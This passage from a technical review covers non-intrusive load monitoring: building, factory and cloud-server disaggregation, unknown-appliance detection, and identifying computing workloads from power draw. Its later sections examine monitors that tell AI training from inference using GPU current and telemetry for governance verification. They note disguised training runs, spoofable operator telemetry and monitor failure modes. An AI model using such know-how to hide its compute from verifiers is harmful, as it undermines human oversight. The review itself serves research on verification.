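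The campus also runs its air conditioning on a fixed schedule, so machines on different floors often start together. This breaks the assumption that loads switch one at a time, but it also helps identify air conditioning as a likely cause when power rises in several buildings at once. Consumption was also much higher during weekday office hours, so Batra and colleagues suggest separate models for weekdays and weekends.

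They then tried combinatorial optimization, training it on half of June and testing it on the other half. They treated each air handler (a unit that blows conditioned air through part of a building) as either on or off. Their error measure is equivalent to NMAE.

| Load | Meter used | F1 | NMAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth-floor air handler | Whole building | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Fifth-floor air handler | Fifth floor only | 0.99 | 0.12 |
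| Chiller | Whole campus | 1 | 0.93 |
| Chiller | One transformer | 1 | 0.93 |

A floor-level meter almost solved the problem for the air handler because it excluded most of the overlapping loads from the measurement. Metering closer to the chiller made no difference, since the chiller already dominated the campus total.

The chiller's results show that a method can detect a load reliably but measure it poorly. The method was always right about whether the chiller was on, but its NMAE was 0.93, only slightly better than the 1.0 it would get by always guessing zero. For one of the other air handlers, the NMAE was 1.42, worse than guessing zero.

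Elevators were harder still. Their idle draw of about 400 W never appears as an event, and their trips were too short to show up at all in one-minute readings. Batra and colleagues had to use one-minute readings because the clocks on the elevator and building meters didn't match.

### Factories

Industrial machines often run together because the production process requires it, and many have variable-speed drives. Factories that make small batches often change their schedules and machine settings, so a pattern learned in one month may not hold in the next. But some factories use large machines that repeat the same cycle every working day, and researchers have separated the loads of these machines well.

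The best example is IMDELD, a dataset from a poultry-feed factory in Brazil. It covers eight machines, including two pelletizers, two milling machines and two exhaust fans. Each machine has roughly three states: off, running without material and running at full load. HIPE, a dataset from a German electronics plant, covers ten machines, most of which have continuously varying power draw.

Studies of these datasets usually report the normalized disaggregation error (NDE), the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared true power. A perfect score is 0, and a method that always predicts 0 W scores 1. The table uses the results that Tanoni and colleagues collected.

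| NDE | Feed factory | Electronics plant |
|---|---|---|
| Best household method in a test by Kalinke and colleagues | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| Average of all the methods in that test | 2.66 | 152.65 |
| Results from other studies | 0.01 to 0.076 | 0.023 to 0.81 |

One of the other studies trained a separate neural network for each machine in the feed factory, and the networks achieved an F1 of 0.96 and an NDE of 0.07. The monitored machines typically all ran at the same time, and equipment without its own meter used 27% of the electricity. Disaggregation can therefore be accurate despite overlap and unmetered equipment, at least when the machines are large and regular and the network was trained on data from the same factory.

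The electronics plant looks harder, and Tanoni and colleagues suggest this is because its machines are more complex. But the studies' methods make the sites hard to compare. The study with an NDE of 0.056 at the electronics plant used an artificial power total that included only the machines of interest. Another study didn't specify which data it used for training and testing, and one study of the feed factory tuned and tested its method on the same data.

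Laboratory results are even less informative about real factories. Several studies using two collections of short, high-frequency recordings report F1 scores above 0.96. But no more than three loads run at once in these recordings, so they don't test the methods on the overlap found in a working plant.

### Scarce ground truth and new sites

More than half of the industrial studies that Tanoni and colleagues reviewed used their own recordings. Equipment varies so much between factories that data from one may be of little use for another, and owners often keep consumption data confidential because it could reveal how they make their products. The public industrial recordings cover less than four months, compared with two years for some household datasets.

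Fabri, Leuthe and colleagues (2025) call the scarcity of labeled data the key challenge for NILM in industry. To reduce labeling work, they use active learning, in which software chooses the examples that would be most useful for a person to label.

Another option is to simulate the data. Internò, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *Industrial Energy Disaggregation with Digital Twin-generated Dataset and Efficient Data Augmentation*, created SIDED, a dataset with a year of one-minute readings for each of nine simulated sites: an office, a dealership and a logistics center in each of Germany, the United States and Japan. The simulator uses physical models of the equipment and real weather data. Internò and colleagues calibrated it against one real site, the German office, where the simulated total over a year differed from the measured total by less than 3%. They have no such check for the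 other eight sites.

They used SIDED to test how well a neural network works at a new site. The network estimated the output of a combined heat and power unit, which burns gas to produce electricity and heat, reducing the site's draw from the grid. They trained the network on five-minute readings from the German office and tested it on five-minute readings from the logistics center in Los Angeles.

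| Training data | NDE | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| German office | 0.451 | 155 kW |
| German office and dealership | 0.305 | 132 kW |
| German office, with rescaled copies | 0.127 | 80 kW |
| German office and dealership, with rescaled copies | 0.093 | 69 kW |
| The Los Angeles site itself | 0.009 | 21 kW |

They made the rescaled copies by multiplying each load's power by *s*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the load's share of the site's total consumption and production. When *s* is 1.73, the office's background equipment falls to 69% of its original power and its electric vehicle chargers rise to 171%. The new total is the sum of the rescaled loads, so the network receives the same behavior in different proportions.

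This reduced the error by more than adding the simulated dealership did. One likely reason is that the office's heat and power unit is rated at 340 kW and the logistics center's at 900 kW. A network trained only on the smaller unit has to extrapolate to the larger one, and rescaling gives it examples at other power levels.

Internò and colleagues report no statistically significant difference between the networks trained with rescaled data and the one trained on the Los Angeles site. But their test compares rankings, so it is a poor measure of the size of the gap. Even the best of the networks trained with rescaled data had ten times the NDE of the one trained on the site, and more than three times the error in watts.

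The simulation also avoids some of the difficulties of a real meter. Every total is the exact sum of five known loads, with no unlabeled equipment, and Internò and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation may not fully represent measurement noise. One of the five loads combines computers, servers and all other small equipment. It is the largest load at each of the German sites, and none of the tests tried to separate the equipment within it.

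## What happens when an unknown kind of load appears?

A standard NILM classifier labels an unknown load as a familiar one. An unknown load is of a kind missing from the training data, such as an air fryer when the software was trained only on kettles, heaters and other older appliances. Recognizing an unfamiliar model of kettle in an unseen building is a different problem, although software can easily mistake one case for the other.

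The misnaming follows from the closed-set assumption that every load the classifier is given belongs to one of the types it was trained on. *Unknown appliance detection for non-intrusive load monitoring using normalized k-nearest neighbors* (Yan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with open-set recognition, in which a method must also handle types that were absent from training. Buildings need open-set recognition because people buy new equipment and training data rarely cover everything already there.

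### A confident wrong answer

Consider a neural network trained to recognize ten appliance types. It typically gives each type a score and converts the scores to probabilities:

probability of type *i* = exp(score *i*) / [exp(score 1) + … + exp(score 10)]

The ten probabilities always add up to 1, so no probability is left for "none of these". The table shows invented scores for a fan heater, which is one of the ten types, and an air fryer, which is not.

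| Type | Score for the heater | Score for the air fryer | Probability in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan heater | 12 | 6 | 92% |
| Kettle | 9 | 3 | 5% |
| Toaster | 8 | 2 | 2% |
| Each of the other seven | 6 | 0 | 0.2% |

The air fryer scores six points lower than the heater on every type, so it fits all ten types worse. But the probabilities depend only on the differences between the types' scores, which are the same in both columns. The network therefore gives a 92% probability that the air fryer is a heater. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, has a similar limitation because its trees can vote only for the ten types.

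Breyer, Plachetka and colleagues (2026), in *eNILM*, measured how unknown devices affect accuracy, using eight devices from FIRED, a set of recordings from a two-person household. They trained a random forest on each possible set of four devices. The median accuracy was 98.5% on events from the devices in training, but 26.4% when the test also included the other four. A classifier that can't label an event "unknown" gets every event from an unknown device wrong, so the size of the drop depends on how common those events are and can't be predicted from the 98.5% alone.

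### Where the unknown load's power goes

If the air fryer draws 1,500 W for 20 minutes a day, it uses 0.5 kWh. An event-based monitor that labels it as the heater adds that 0.5 kWh to the heater's reported consumption. If the heater itself uses 0.5 kWh a day, its reported consumption doubles, but the appliance figures still add up to the building's total. Combinatorial optimization can also split the 1,500 W among several appliances.

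A method with a remainder can put the air fryer's power there instead, as Kolter and Jaakkola's method does with its catch-all component. The estimates for the familiar appliances may then stay accurate, but the air fryer is lumped in with everything else the method can't explain.

Separate neural networks for each appliance can make a different mistake, because their estimates don't have to add up to the total. The heater's network and the kettle's network might both assign the same 1,500 W to their own appliance, or neither might. A sum above the meter reading would at least reveal an error.

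### Rejecting uncertain answers

The simplest remedy is to label an event "unknown" when the highest probability falls below a threshold. In the example above, a 90% threshold would accept the air fryer as a heater, while a 95% threshold would reject both the air fryer and the real heater.

In *Advanced Filtering of Unknown Devices in Event-Based NILM* (2025), Breyer, Alizai and colleagues tested this remedy on the FIRED dataset. They trained classifiers on an espresso machine, a kitchen spotlight, an oven and a fume extractor, held out a refrigerator, a kettle, a television and a coffee grinder as unknown devices, and then swapped the two groups. Power alone could not separate the groups, because the kettle's power was similar to the oven's and the refrigerator's was similar to the espresso machine's. The classifiers also received each event's reactive power and three numbers summarizing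 its harmonics.

Breyer and colleagues chose thresholds that still accepted almost all familiar events. At these thresholds, single classifiers generally detected less than 35% of the unknown events. Combining several classifiers, for example by adding their probabilities, raised this to over 70%. They concluded that simple thresholds were inadequate however carefully they tuned the classifiers.

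### Measuring distance from familiar loads

Another approach is to ask how close a new event is to the examples of each familiar type. This requires a feature space, in which each event is a point and events from the same type of appliance lie close together. De Baets (2018), in *Machine Learning for Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring*, used a neural network to learn such a space:

1. Convert each appliance's voltage-current trajectory into a grid of pixels.
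2. Arrange the images in pairs, labeled only as "same type" or "different types".
3. Pass both images in a pair through identical copies of a network, known together as a Siamese network. Each copy converts its image into a point in the feature space.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the penalty ½ [*y* × *d* + (1 − *y*) × max(*m* − *d*, 0)]. Here *d* is the distance between the points, *y* is 1 for the same type and 0 for different types, and *m* is 50. Pairs of the same type incur a penalty for any distance, and pairs of different types only for being closer than 50.
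5. Group the points with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that looks for crowded regions and leaves isolated points out.
6. Convert a new event into a point and measure its distance to the nearest point in the crowded part of a cluster. If the distance is below 0.2, the event joins that cluster. Otherwise the software labels it "unidentified".

De Baets tried this on 1,074 recordings of eleven appliance types from 55 homes. The clusters agreed with the true types on up to 99.6% of pairs of recordings. Randomly sorting eleven equally common types into eleven equal groups would already agree on about 83% of pairs, so 99.6% is slightly less impressive than it sounds. The network had also trained on all these recordings, so the result shows only that it can separate types it has already seen. Training doesn't require it to keep a twelfth type apart from the other eleven, and an appliance with a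 similar trajectory could end up in one of their clusters.

Yan and colleagues measure an event's normalized distance to its nearest neighbors, using a few features derived from the current and no neural network. They reject an event as unknown if its distance exceeds a cut-off set at a percentile. A cut-off at the 95th percentile of the distances for familiar events, for example, would reject about 5% of familiar events by design. They report F1 scores above 91% for detecting unknown appliances on two public datasets, comparable to or better than those of deep networks.

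### Models of familiar loads only

A one-class model learns to recognize familiar events from examples of those events alone. The same idea could apply to a processor, with its declared work as the familiar class.

One such model, the Local Outlier Factor (LOF), labels an event unknown if the feature space around it is much emptier than the space around its neighbors. In the 2025 tests on FIRED, LOF had precision and recall above 93% for unknown events and rejected less than 7% of familiar ones. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the familiar events, did much worse and mostly separated high-power devices from low-power ones.

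These tests were easier than real monitoring in some ways. Breyer and colleagues calculated the features from each device's own meter, so other loads could not distort them. They also added synthetic events to make up for devices that rarely switched. In another check without synthetic events, they included all the household's detectable devices and used a separate LOF model for each familiar device. F1 was still at least 93%, although recall fell to 87% with one of the two sets of familiar devices.

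Local outlier factor (LOF) failed when it was trained on one home and tested on another. The training data came from FIRED, and the test data came from a refrigerator, a kettle and a television in UK-DALE. LOF flagged every event as unknown, which was correct when those appliance types were missing from the training data but wrong when they were included. The perfect score in the first case is therefore poor evidence that LOF can recognize a new type of appliance.

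### The cost of a stricter threshold

All of these methods need a cut-off, and moving it to catch more unknown loads also rejects more familiar ones. For illustration, suppose distances from the familiar examples follow bell curves, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3 for familiar events, and a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of 4 for unknown events. The last column assumes that 50 of every 1,000 events are unknown.

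| Flag events beyond | Unknown events caught | Familiar events rejected | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 31% | 0.4% | 81% |
| 15 | 60% | 5% | 40% |
| 12 | 84% | 25% | 15% |

The strictest cut-off catches 42 of the 50 unknown events but also flags about 240 familiar ones. Someone who has to investigate every flag might reasonably prefer a less strict cut-off, even though it would miss more unknown events.

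A filter that flags 93% of unknown events and 7% of familiar ones looks accurate when half the devices are unknown, as in the main FIRED tests. If only 100 of 10,000 events were unknown, it would flag 93 of them and 693 familiar events, so about 12% of its flags would be correct.

The 2026 tests show a similar trade-off between models. Breyer and colleagues compared LOF with isolation forests, which count an event as unusual if a few random splits of the data separate it from the rest. The isolation forests were good at catching unknown events, but sometimes rejected up to 20% of the events from a familiar device. LOF tended to reject fewer familiar events but miss more unknown ones. Its scores for detecting unknown events were typically lower than in the 2025 tests. In the 2026 tests, the features came from the household's total power, and the researchers had not tuned the model with knowledge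 of the devices it would face.

### Grouping the unexplained events

If many unknown events resemble one another, they probably come from the same appliance, and software can use them to learn to recognize it.

eNILM does this with a separate one-class model for each familiar device. When no model accepts an event, the event goes into a pool. Once the pool is large enough (500 events worked best), a clustering algorithm looks for groups, and each group becomes the training data for a new one-class model. The existing models stay unchanged. Breyer and colleagues contrast this with earlier designs that need retraining for each new device, including the one in Lan, Luo and colleagues (2025), *Analytic Continual Learning-Based Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring Adaptive to Diverse New Appliances*.

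The average clustering accuracy on FIRED was at least 91%. However, this measure labels each cluster with the device that supplied most of its events, so splitting one device into many clusters doesn't lower the score. In a harder test, eNILM started without any trained models and processed FIRED's events in order. With the better clustering algorithm, it began recognizing devices after about four hours of recordings. It learned the frequently used ones but could not learn the rarely used ones by itself.

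The better algorithm needed at least 10 similar events to form a cluster, which is a serious limitation for any load that seldom switches. When the minimum was set to 44, it missed the devices with very few events. A machine that starts once and runs for weeks would produce a single event, too few to form a cluster however large the machine is.

Slow readings also reduced eNILM's accuracy. On DARCK, a set of recordings from another two-person household with one reading of real power per second, its average F1 for 36 of the devices was below 0.15. A conventional classifier trained with labels for every device reached only 0.23, so most of the difficulty probably lay in the data rather than in the devices being unknown.

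### Noticing a load is easier than naming it

At best, these methods can show that a group of events is unfamiliar and that the events resemble one another, and describe the load that produced them. They might describe it as drawing 1,500 W with almost no reactive power for 20 minutes most evenings. Such a load could be an air fryer or a small heater on a timer.

These methods need a person to name or describe an unknown load. De Baets proposes asking the user what the appliance is, and eNILM also relies on the user to name each new cluster. Wang and colleagues' model can search for an appliance that was missing from its training data, but only after someone describes it in words.

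An unfamiliar event may come from a familiar appliance. For *Training non-intrusive load monitoring algorithms without supervision from sub-meters* (2024), Castangia, Girmay and colleagues collected total power readings from 100 Italian homes and marked by hand when appliances started and stopped. Their training set needed 40 distinct power patterns for dishwashers and 45 for washing machines, because the pattern varies with the manufacturer and the chosen program. A familiar washing machine can therefore look like an unknown load when it runs an unfamiliar program. A faulty machine can also look like one. Breyer and colleagues describe a method by Azizi and colleagues that uses the frequency of the unusual events to help distinguish a malfunction from a new device.

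Castangia and colleagues keep people involved for this reason. When their software detects an appliance in a new home, the resident confirms it before the software stores that appliance's power levels. If the software doesn't detect an expected appliance for some time, the researchers inspect the home's readings, label the cycles it missed and retrain it. They call model training "a never ending process", although they expect updates to become less frequent as their collection of patterns grows.

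## Can the power drawn by one machine show what it is computing?

When a meter measures only one machine, the task is reduced to classifying what that machine is doing. Researchers have tried this with televisions, web browsers, scientific computers and AI processors, and most of their scores are much higher than those for separating a household's total power draw into individual appliances.

### Films and web pages

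In *Multimedia Content Identification Through Smart Meter Power Usage Profiles* (2012), Greveler, Glösekötter and colleagues identified films from the readings that a German house's electricity meter took every two seconds. The household's television drew about 70 W more for a white picture than for a black one, so its power followed the film's brightness. The researchers predicted the television's power from the brightness of every frame, then looked for a stretch of meter readings with the same shape. For the first five minutes of two films and a television episode, the correlation between predicted and measured power was 0.93 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match.

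Only lights and standby equipment were running at the time, so the house's meter measured almost only the television. Success also depended on the television and the program. A Sony set never produced a correlation above the cut-off of 0.85. On the household's own set, the daily news was impossible to identify because the studio's brightness hardly changes. *Identification of TV Channel Watching from Smart Meter Data Using Energy Disaggregation* (2020) later reported 93.6% accuracy in matching household readings to 20 television channels.

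Greveler and colleagues had an advantage over NILMFormer, which failed to follow a television in an unfamiliar house. They had the film itself and could calculate the power draw it should produce, while NILMFormer had to recognize televisions in general.

In *Current Events* (2013), Clark, Mustafa and colleagues identified the web pages a computer was loading by measuring the current at its outlet. They took 250,000 readings a second while the computer loaded 51 pages, each at least 90 times. They then trained a separate classifier to recognize each page from how strongly the current fluctuated in each of 500 frequency bands. Precision and recall were both 99%. When the computer loaded 441 other pages, the false-positive rate was below 2%.

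A classifier trained on one computer sometimes mistook that machine's other regular activity for a web page. After training on two computers, it could label new recordings from either. Most of the useful information was at frequencies below 10 kHz, so a meter that sampled much more slowly might have been enough.

### Programs on scientific computers

Operators of large scientific computers have reason to want this kind of monitoring to detect misuse. In 2014, researchers were caught mining cryptocurrency on a computer funded by the US National Science Foundation. Job records may not reveal such misuse, because they may give only a program's file name, which the user can choose.

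Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, tried to identify programs from the current drawn by a rack at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They compare the task with NILM but note that most appliances have a few long-lasting states, while a program's activity can change very quickly. Their sensor took 120 readings a second. They ran twelve benchmark programs, which imitate common scientific calculations, 50 times each, and left out two that finished too quickly.

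The software divided each recording into two-second windows and calculated features such as the spread of the current and its pattern over time. A random forest then labeled each group of four windows, or eight seconds of current. The table gives the results when one program ran at a time.

| Program | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| AMG, GTC and miniFE | 100% | 100% |
| BT | 94% | 97% |
| LU | 89% | 100% |
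| SP | 94% | 84% |
| MG | 100% | 55% |
| EP | 51% | 76% |
| CG | 50% | 3% |
| IS | 17% | 100% |

The three programs with perfect scores used the most power and had prominent patterns. EP and CG drew nearly constant current, so the software often mistook one for the other. It found every run of IS, a sorting program, but also labeled parts of most other programs as IS.

Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues (2021), in *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*, applied the same idea to a single IBM server. They measured its power at the wall 200 times a second while it ran six benchmarks of the same type for about five minutes each. They trained a nearest-neighbor classifier on four runs of each program and tested it on two more. This kind of classifier compares each new stretch of the recording with the training examples and copies the label of the closest one.

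They scored it by macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class. Macro-F1 was 98% when every program used the same number of processor threads. It fell to 85% in a second test, where the programs used a different method of dividing up their work and the number of threads varied between runs, but it improved when each combination of program and thread count had its own label. The same program can therefore have a different power signature when it runs on a different share of the machine.

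The choice of classifier made little difference, with six types averaging between 92 and 98% accuracy. Preparing the data mattered more. Accuracy fell from 95 to 70% when Köhler and colleagues did not put all the features on a similar scale.

### Sequences of familiar tasks

A real job often consists of several tasks in a row. A classifier that matches whole recordings can recognize such a job only if it trained on that exact job, even if it trained on each task separately. *Phase Recognition from Power Traces of HPC Workloads* (Granados, Probst and colleagues) instead divides a recording into phases and matches each phase to a kernel, the paper's term for the smallest task the software can recognize.

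1. The software looks for moments when the statistics of the power change abruptly.
2. It treats the stretch between any two of these moments as a possible phase, including long stretches with other changes inside them.
3. A random forest assigns a kernel to each possible phase. The software scores the match from 0 to 1, based on how many trees agree and how closely the phase resembles a training example.
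4. The software multiplies each score by the length of the phase, and chooses the set of phases that covers the recording with the highest total.

Suppose a 600-second recording has one abrupt change, at 200 seconds. The first part matches a matrix calculation with a score of 0.9, and the second matches a sorting program with a score of 0.8. The whole recording matches a single kernel with a score of 0.6. The software multiplies each score by the length of the match in seconds. Two phases total 0.9 × 200 + 0.8 × 400 = 500, and one phase totals 0.6 × 600 = 360, so the software chooses two phases. Without the multiplication, many short, poor matches could add up to more than one long, good match.

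Granados and colleagues used 388 recordings of 21 kernels running on two ordinary computers, with power measured at the wall once a second. For each test, they joined five recordings left out of the training data. On average, the software assigned 78% of the readings to the right kernel, compared with 85% accuracy when it identified one complete recording. It found 99% of the true boundaries between recordings, but most of the boundaries it proposed were false.

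Each recording began and ended with idle time, which made the boundaries easier to find. A job that moved directly from one task to the next might be harder to divide. Granados and colleagues also didn't test sequences that contained an unknown kernel.

### Telling training from inference

The scientific programs ran mostly on general-purpose processors, while AI systems run mainly on graphics processing units (GPUs). A verifier would also want to classify AI work broadly, as training or inference for example, rather than identify a particular program.

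Training and inference should draw power differently because they involve different computations. A training step has three parts. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of examples. In the backward pass, the software calculates how to change each parameter to reduce the error. The optimizer update then makes the changes. Inference needs only the forward pass. The optimizer update probably spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, so the processor's current briefly becomes quieter.

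In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) looked for this pattern in the current supplied to one Nvidia H200, a data-center GPU. They clamped a Rogowski probe, a coil that senses changes in current, around its power cables and took about 10 million readings a second. The probe can't measure a steady current, and none of their classifier's 30 features depended on how large the fluctuations were. The classifier therefore had to use the rhythm and frequencies of the current instead of the GPU's total power.

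The researchers made 930 five-second recordings. Seventeen publicly available language models, each running inference and three forms of training, produced 680 of them. The other 250 came from 25 workloads that didn't involve AI, including an idle processor. One random forest classified each recording as AI or non-AI, and a second then classified the AI recordings as training or inference.

When Gargiulo and Kulp tested the classifier on models it hadn't trained on, it reached 97% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.955. Always answering "training" would have been 55% accurate. They then repeated the test with fewer readings per second.

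| Readings per second | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 million | 96.6% | 0.955 |
| 610,000 | 96.8% | 0.959 |
| 153,000 | 94.9% | 0.930 |
| 76,000 | 92.1% | 0.901 |
| 38,000 | 94.6% | 0.928 |

Reducing the sampling rate by a factor of 256 lowered accuracy by only two percentage points. Almost all of the fluctuation was below 20 kHz, and the parts of a training step differed most clearly below 200 Hz, so a much slower meter might still work. But the slowest rate tested was 38,000 readings a second, far more than an ordinary electricity meter can take.

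The 97% also comes from a fairly narrow test. All the recordings came from one processor, and the largest model had 21 billion parameters. The inference runs repeated forward passes over prompts without generating any text, whereas a chatbot spends much of its time generating it. Gargiulo and Kulp also ensured that every training recording contained at least one complete optimizer update, so the result doesn't cover recordings that capture only part of a training step.

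### Signals from inside the processor

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used telemetry, the measurements a processor reports about itself. They recorded nine signals once a second: power, temperature, two clock speeds, two measures of how busy the processor and its memory were, memory in use, and the data sent and received. They made 1,404 runs of training, inference and other computing across nine types of Nvidia GPU.

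Rahman and Tajdari's random forest classified each 30-second window as training or not. Its accuracy was 98.2%, and it wrongly flagged 3.06% of the windows without training. The accuracy figure covers nearly all the runs, including some they had deliberately disguised, which can make training harder to detect. When they used only ordinary work and tested the classifier on a workload left out of its training data, average accuracy was 97.6%.

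A day contains 2,880 separate 30-second windows. At a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, a processor that never trained a model would produce about 88 false flags a day. The errors would probably be concentrated in a few kinds of work, so some processors would produce many more false flags than others. A verifier would need to combine evidence from many windows before acting.

Power is only one of the nine signals, so the 98.2% doesn't show how well power alone would do. An electricity meter can't measure how much memory a processor is using or how much data it sends. The operator's software also controls the telemetry, so an outside verifier would need hardware that prevents false readings. An external probe avoids that problem but requires physical access to the machine.

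Training on a piece of text uses about three times as much energy as reading it during inference, because the backward pass takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari argue that this makes energy a particularly reliable clue. But a meter doesn't record how much text the model processed, and inference on three times as much text could use the same amount of energy as training. A verifier therefore can't use the difference per piece of text to determine which activity is using the power.

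Their work is the best evidence so far on whether such a classifier can transfer to new hardware. They trained it on eight types of GPU and tested it on the ninth, repeating this for every type. Accuracy was 100% for eight of the nine and over 99% for the other. A classifier trained on a single type of data-center GPU was consistently over 90% accurate on other data-center types, but one trained on a single consumer card was often less than 50% accurate on data-center GPUs, which is worse than random guessing.

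One likely reason is that the processors differ in scale. The smallest consumer card had 6 GB of memory and the largest data-center processor had 192 GB, so a level of memory use or power that is high for one can be low for the other. Training on many types of processor gives the software examples of different scales. Wang and colleagues' household model had a similar problem with scale.

The near-perfect scores on new hardware show that the classifier can handle a new processor, but a new processor running new work could be harder. Rahman and Tajdari ran many of the same workloads on several types of GPU, so the classifier had probably already trained on much of the test work, on different processors.

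### Learning only the declared work

Both classifiers need examples of training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead tested a one-class model trained only on the work an operator had declared. Similar models are used to flag unknown appliances.

Kimpson used a Rogowski probe to record 23.4 hours of current on one H200, at about 200,000 readings a second. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. Kimpson trained an isolation forest on five-second windows of this work to score how unusual each new window was, then set a threshold that 5% of the windows in a separate recording of declared work would exceed.

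On a separate test day, the model flagged 0.6% of text-generation windows and 0.1% of idle windows. Both rates were well below 5% because the idle recording used to set the threshold happened to look unusual, which raised the threshold. The model flagged every window of undisguised training in the development recordings, even though it had never trained on an example of training.

To reduce false alarms further, Kimpson started an alarm only when at least three of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold. This rule produced one false alarm in 8.35 hours of idle time and none during text generation. But the test day included less than half an hour of text generation, so the true rate during text generation could be as high as about six false alarms an hour.

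The model depends heavily on its reference, the recordings used to train it on declared work and set its threshold. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time on the test day. When he left out prompt reading, it flagged every window of prompt reading. These failures would at least be obvious to the verifier.

In a different mistake, Kimpson trained the model on text generation alone but set the threshold using recordings of both text generation and idle time. The model scored idle time as highly unusual, which raised the threshold. The monitor then raised no alarms on text generation or idle time, but it also flagged only 0.17% of windows of ordinary training. Someone who judged it by its false alarms would have concluded that it was working perfectly. Kimpson therefore recommends periodically running some known training to check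 that the monitor flags it.

The current can also change from day to day. In an exploratory test, Kimpson built a reference from about four minutes of one text-generation run. This reference flagged 11% of the rest of that run and 29% of text generation on other days. A reference covering several days was much more stable, but Kimpson had only five text-generation runs to test it on.

An alarm from this monitor shows only that the work looked unlike what was declared, so a verifier would still have to find out what caused it. The monitor was also in alarm for 99.8% of the time that the processor ran work unrelated to AI, and the scores for that work and for training covered the same range. It flagged a run that carried out the steps of training but discarded every update, so that no model learned.

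Kimpson also independently tested both published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on recordings of a small language model reading prompts. One version mislabeled 2.4% of the windows as training, and the other mislabeled all of them. Both had been trained on recordings from the same model of GPU that Kimpson used, so matching the hardware wasn't enough to make a classifier reliable on another researcher's workload.

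Declaring all the work would be harder at an AI company than in this experiment. Kimpson used one model with 168 million parameters, whereas a company may serve many far larger models to users whose demand keeps changing. The reference would have to include every declared workload, and Kimpson didn't test how its size or cost would grow.

### Many machines behind one meter

None of these studies measured many machines running different work behind one meter. Granados and colleagues combined tasks in sequence but never at the same time, and Köhler and colleagues left simultaneous workloads to future work. Some of Rahman and Tajdari's jobs ran across as many as eight GPUs, but each GPU supplied its own telemetry. Kimpson didn't try using one probe for several GPUs.

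Copos and Peisert came closest. They measured a rack of 36 computers with a single sensor, but ran only one program on the rack at a time. To imitate a rack running several programs at once, they added recordings of other programs to a recording of one, starting each added recording at a random point.

Average accuracy fell as Copos and Peisert added more programs to the total, though it stayed above random guessing. The drop varied widely between programs. With ten other programs in the total, precision and recall for miniFE were still 93%, while the results for SP became much worse. Precision generally fell more than recall, so the software still found many of the programs it was looking for but increasingly reported them when they weren't there. Copos and Peisert tried several ways of filtering out the other programs, with limited success.

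Adding recordings makes sense for this rack because its scheduler gave each computer to only one program at a time. Programs that share a computer can interfere with one another, and Köhler and colleagues note that the programs' combined power may then differ from the sum of their separate measurements. But each of Copos and Peisert's recordings covered the entire rack, including any idle computers, so the sum of eleven recordings is closer to the power of eleven racks running one program each than to that of one rack shared by eleven programs.

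## Can one job's power be recovered from a shared server or rack?

Researchers have estimated the power of individual jobs on shared cloud servers with fairly low errors, but their software already had a list of the running jobs. The main example is WattScope (Guan, Bashir, Irwin and Shenoy, 2023), which adapts a NILM toolkit made for buildings to power readings from servers and racks. WattScope estimates how much power each known job draws, whereas Copos and Peisert tried to work out which program was running on a rack.

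### How WattScope works

1. Build a library of models, one for each type of job.
2. Get a list of the jobs on the server from the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines, and select the matching models.
3. Give each model the server's last 100 readings of total power.
4. Each model's recurrent network then estimates the power of its own job.

Guan and colleagues used one reading every five minutes, so 100 readings cover a little over eight hours. That is long enough to include much of a job's daily rise and fall, but the network can't use any pattern shorter than five minutes.

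The scheduler's list of running jobs removes most of the ambiguity that makes household NILM hard. Without it, 40 jobs that could each be running or not would have about a trillion possible combinations. The list reduces these to one, although each job's power still varies.

### Why cloud jobs might be easier than appliances

Guan and colleagues were optimistic because most jobs in records of real cloud workloads drew little power, varied little and repeated regularly. Of the jobs they sampled from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, only 12.3% had a standard deviation larger than their mean. By comparison, a 2,000 W kettle that runs for three minutes a day has a standard deviation about 22 times its mean.

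This definition of steady is generous. A job that spends half its time at 0 W and half at 200 W has a mean and a standard deviation of 100 W, so it would not be among the 12.3%.

Steady background jobs make disaggregation easier because they don't hide changes in the job of interest. But if that job is steady too, it is hard to distinguish in the total, like a smoke alarm in a house's power draw. A neural network can still estimate the job's power well by learning what jobs of that type usually draw, but the information behind that estimate comes mostly from the library and the scheduler, with very little from the meter.

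### Five jobs on one server

In their first experiment, Guan and colleagues put five jobs on a server and compared WattScope with two simpler methods.

| Method | Average normalized error |
|---|---|
| WattScope | 22.4% |
| Constant guess | 32.5% |
| Combinatorial optimization | 105% |

Combinatorial optimization, which looks for the set of states that best fits each reading, did worse than always predicting zero would have. WattScope did better than the constant guess, but its error was still 69% as large.

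WattScope's improvement over the constant guess was modest by household standards. NILMFormer beat the constant guess by a wider margin for all four appliances in the familiar UK-DALE house, though it used one-minute readings, and WattScope's five-minute readings may have limited its accuracy. WattScope's 22.4% therefore looks good partly because cloud jobs are easy to guess.

### Forty jobs on each of 1,100 servers

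The second experiment covered 1,100 servers with about 40 jobs each, and the normalized error averaged about 9%. Error fell as the number of background jobs increased, whereas Copos and Peisert's accuracy fell as they added programs to a rack's total.

Averaging probably explains part of this. If *N* background jobs vary independently, each with mean power *m* and standard deviation *s*, their total has a mean of *Nm* but a standard deviation of only *s*√*N*. One job's rise often coincides with another's fall, so the total varies less relative to its mean as *N* grows. The table shows the effect for hypothetical jobs, each with a mean of 10 W and a standard deviation of 5 W.

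| Background jobs | Mean total | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 W | 10 W | 25% |
| 39 | 390 W | 31 W | 8% |
| 400 | 4,000 W | 100 W | 2.5% |

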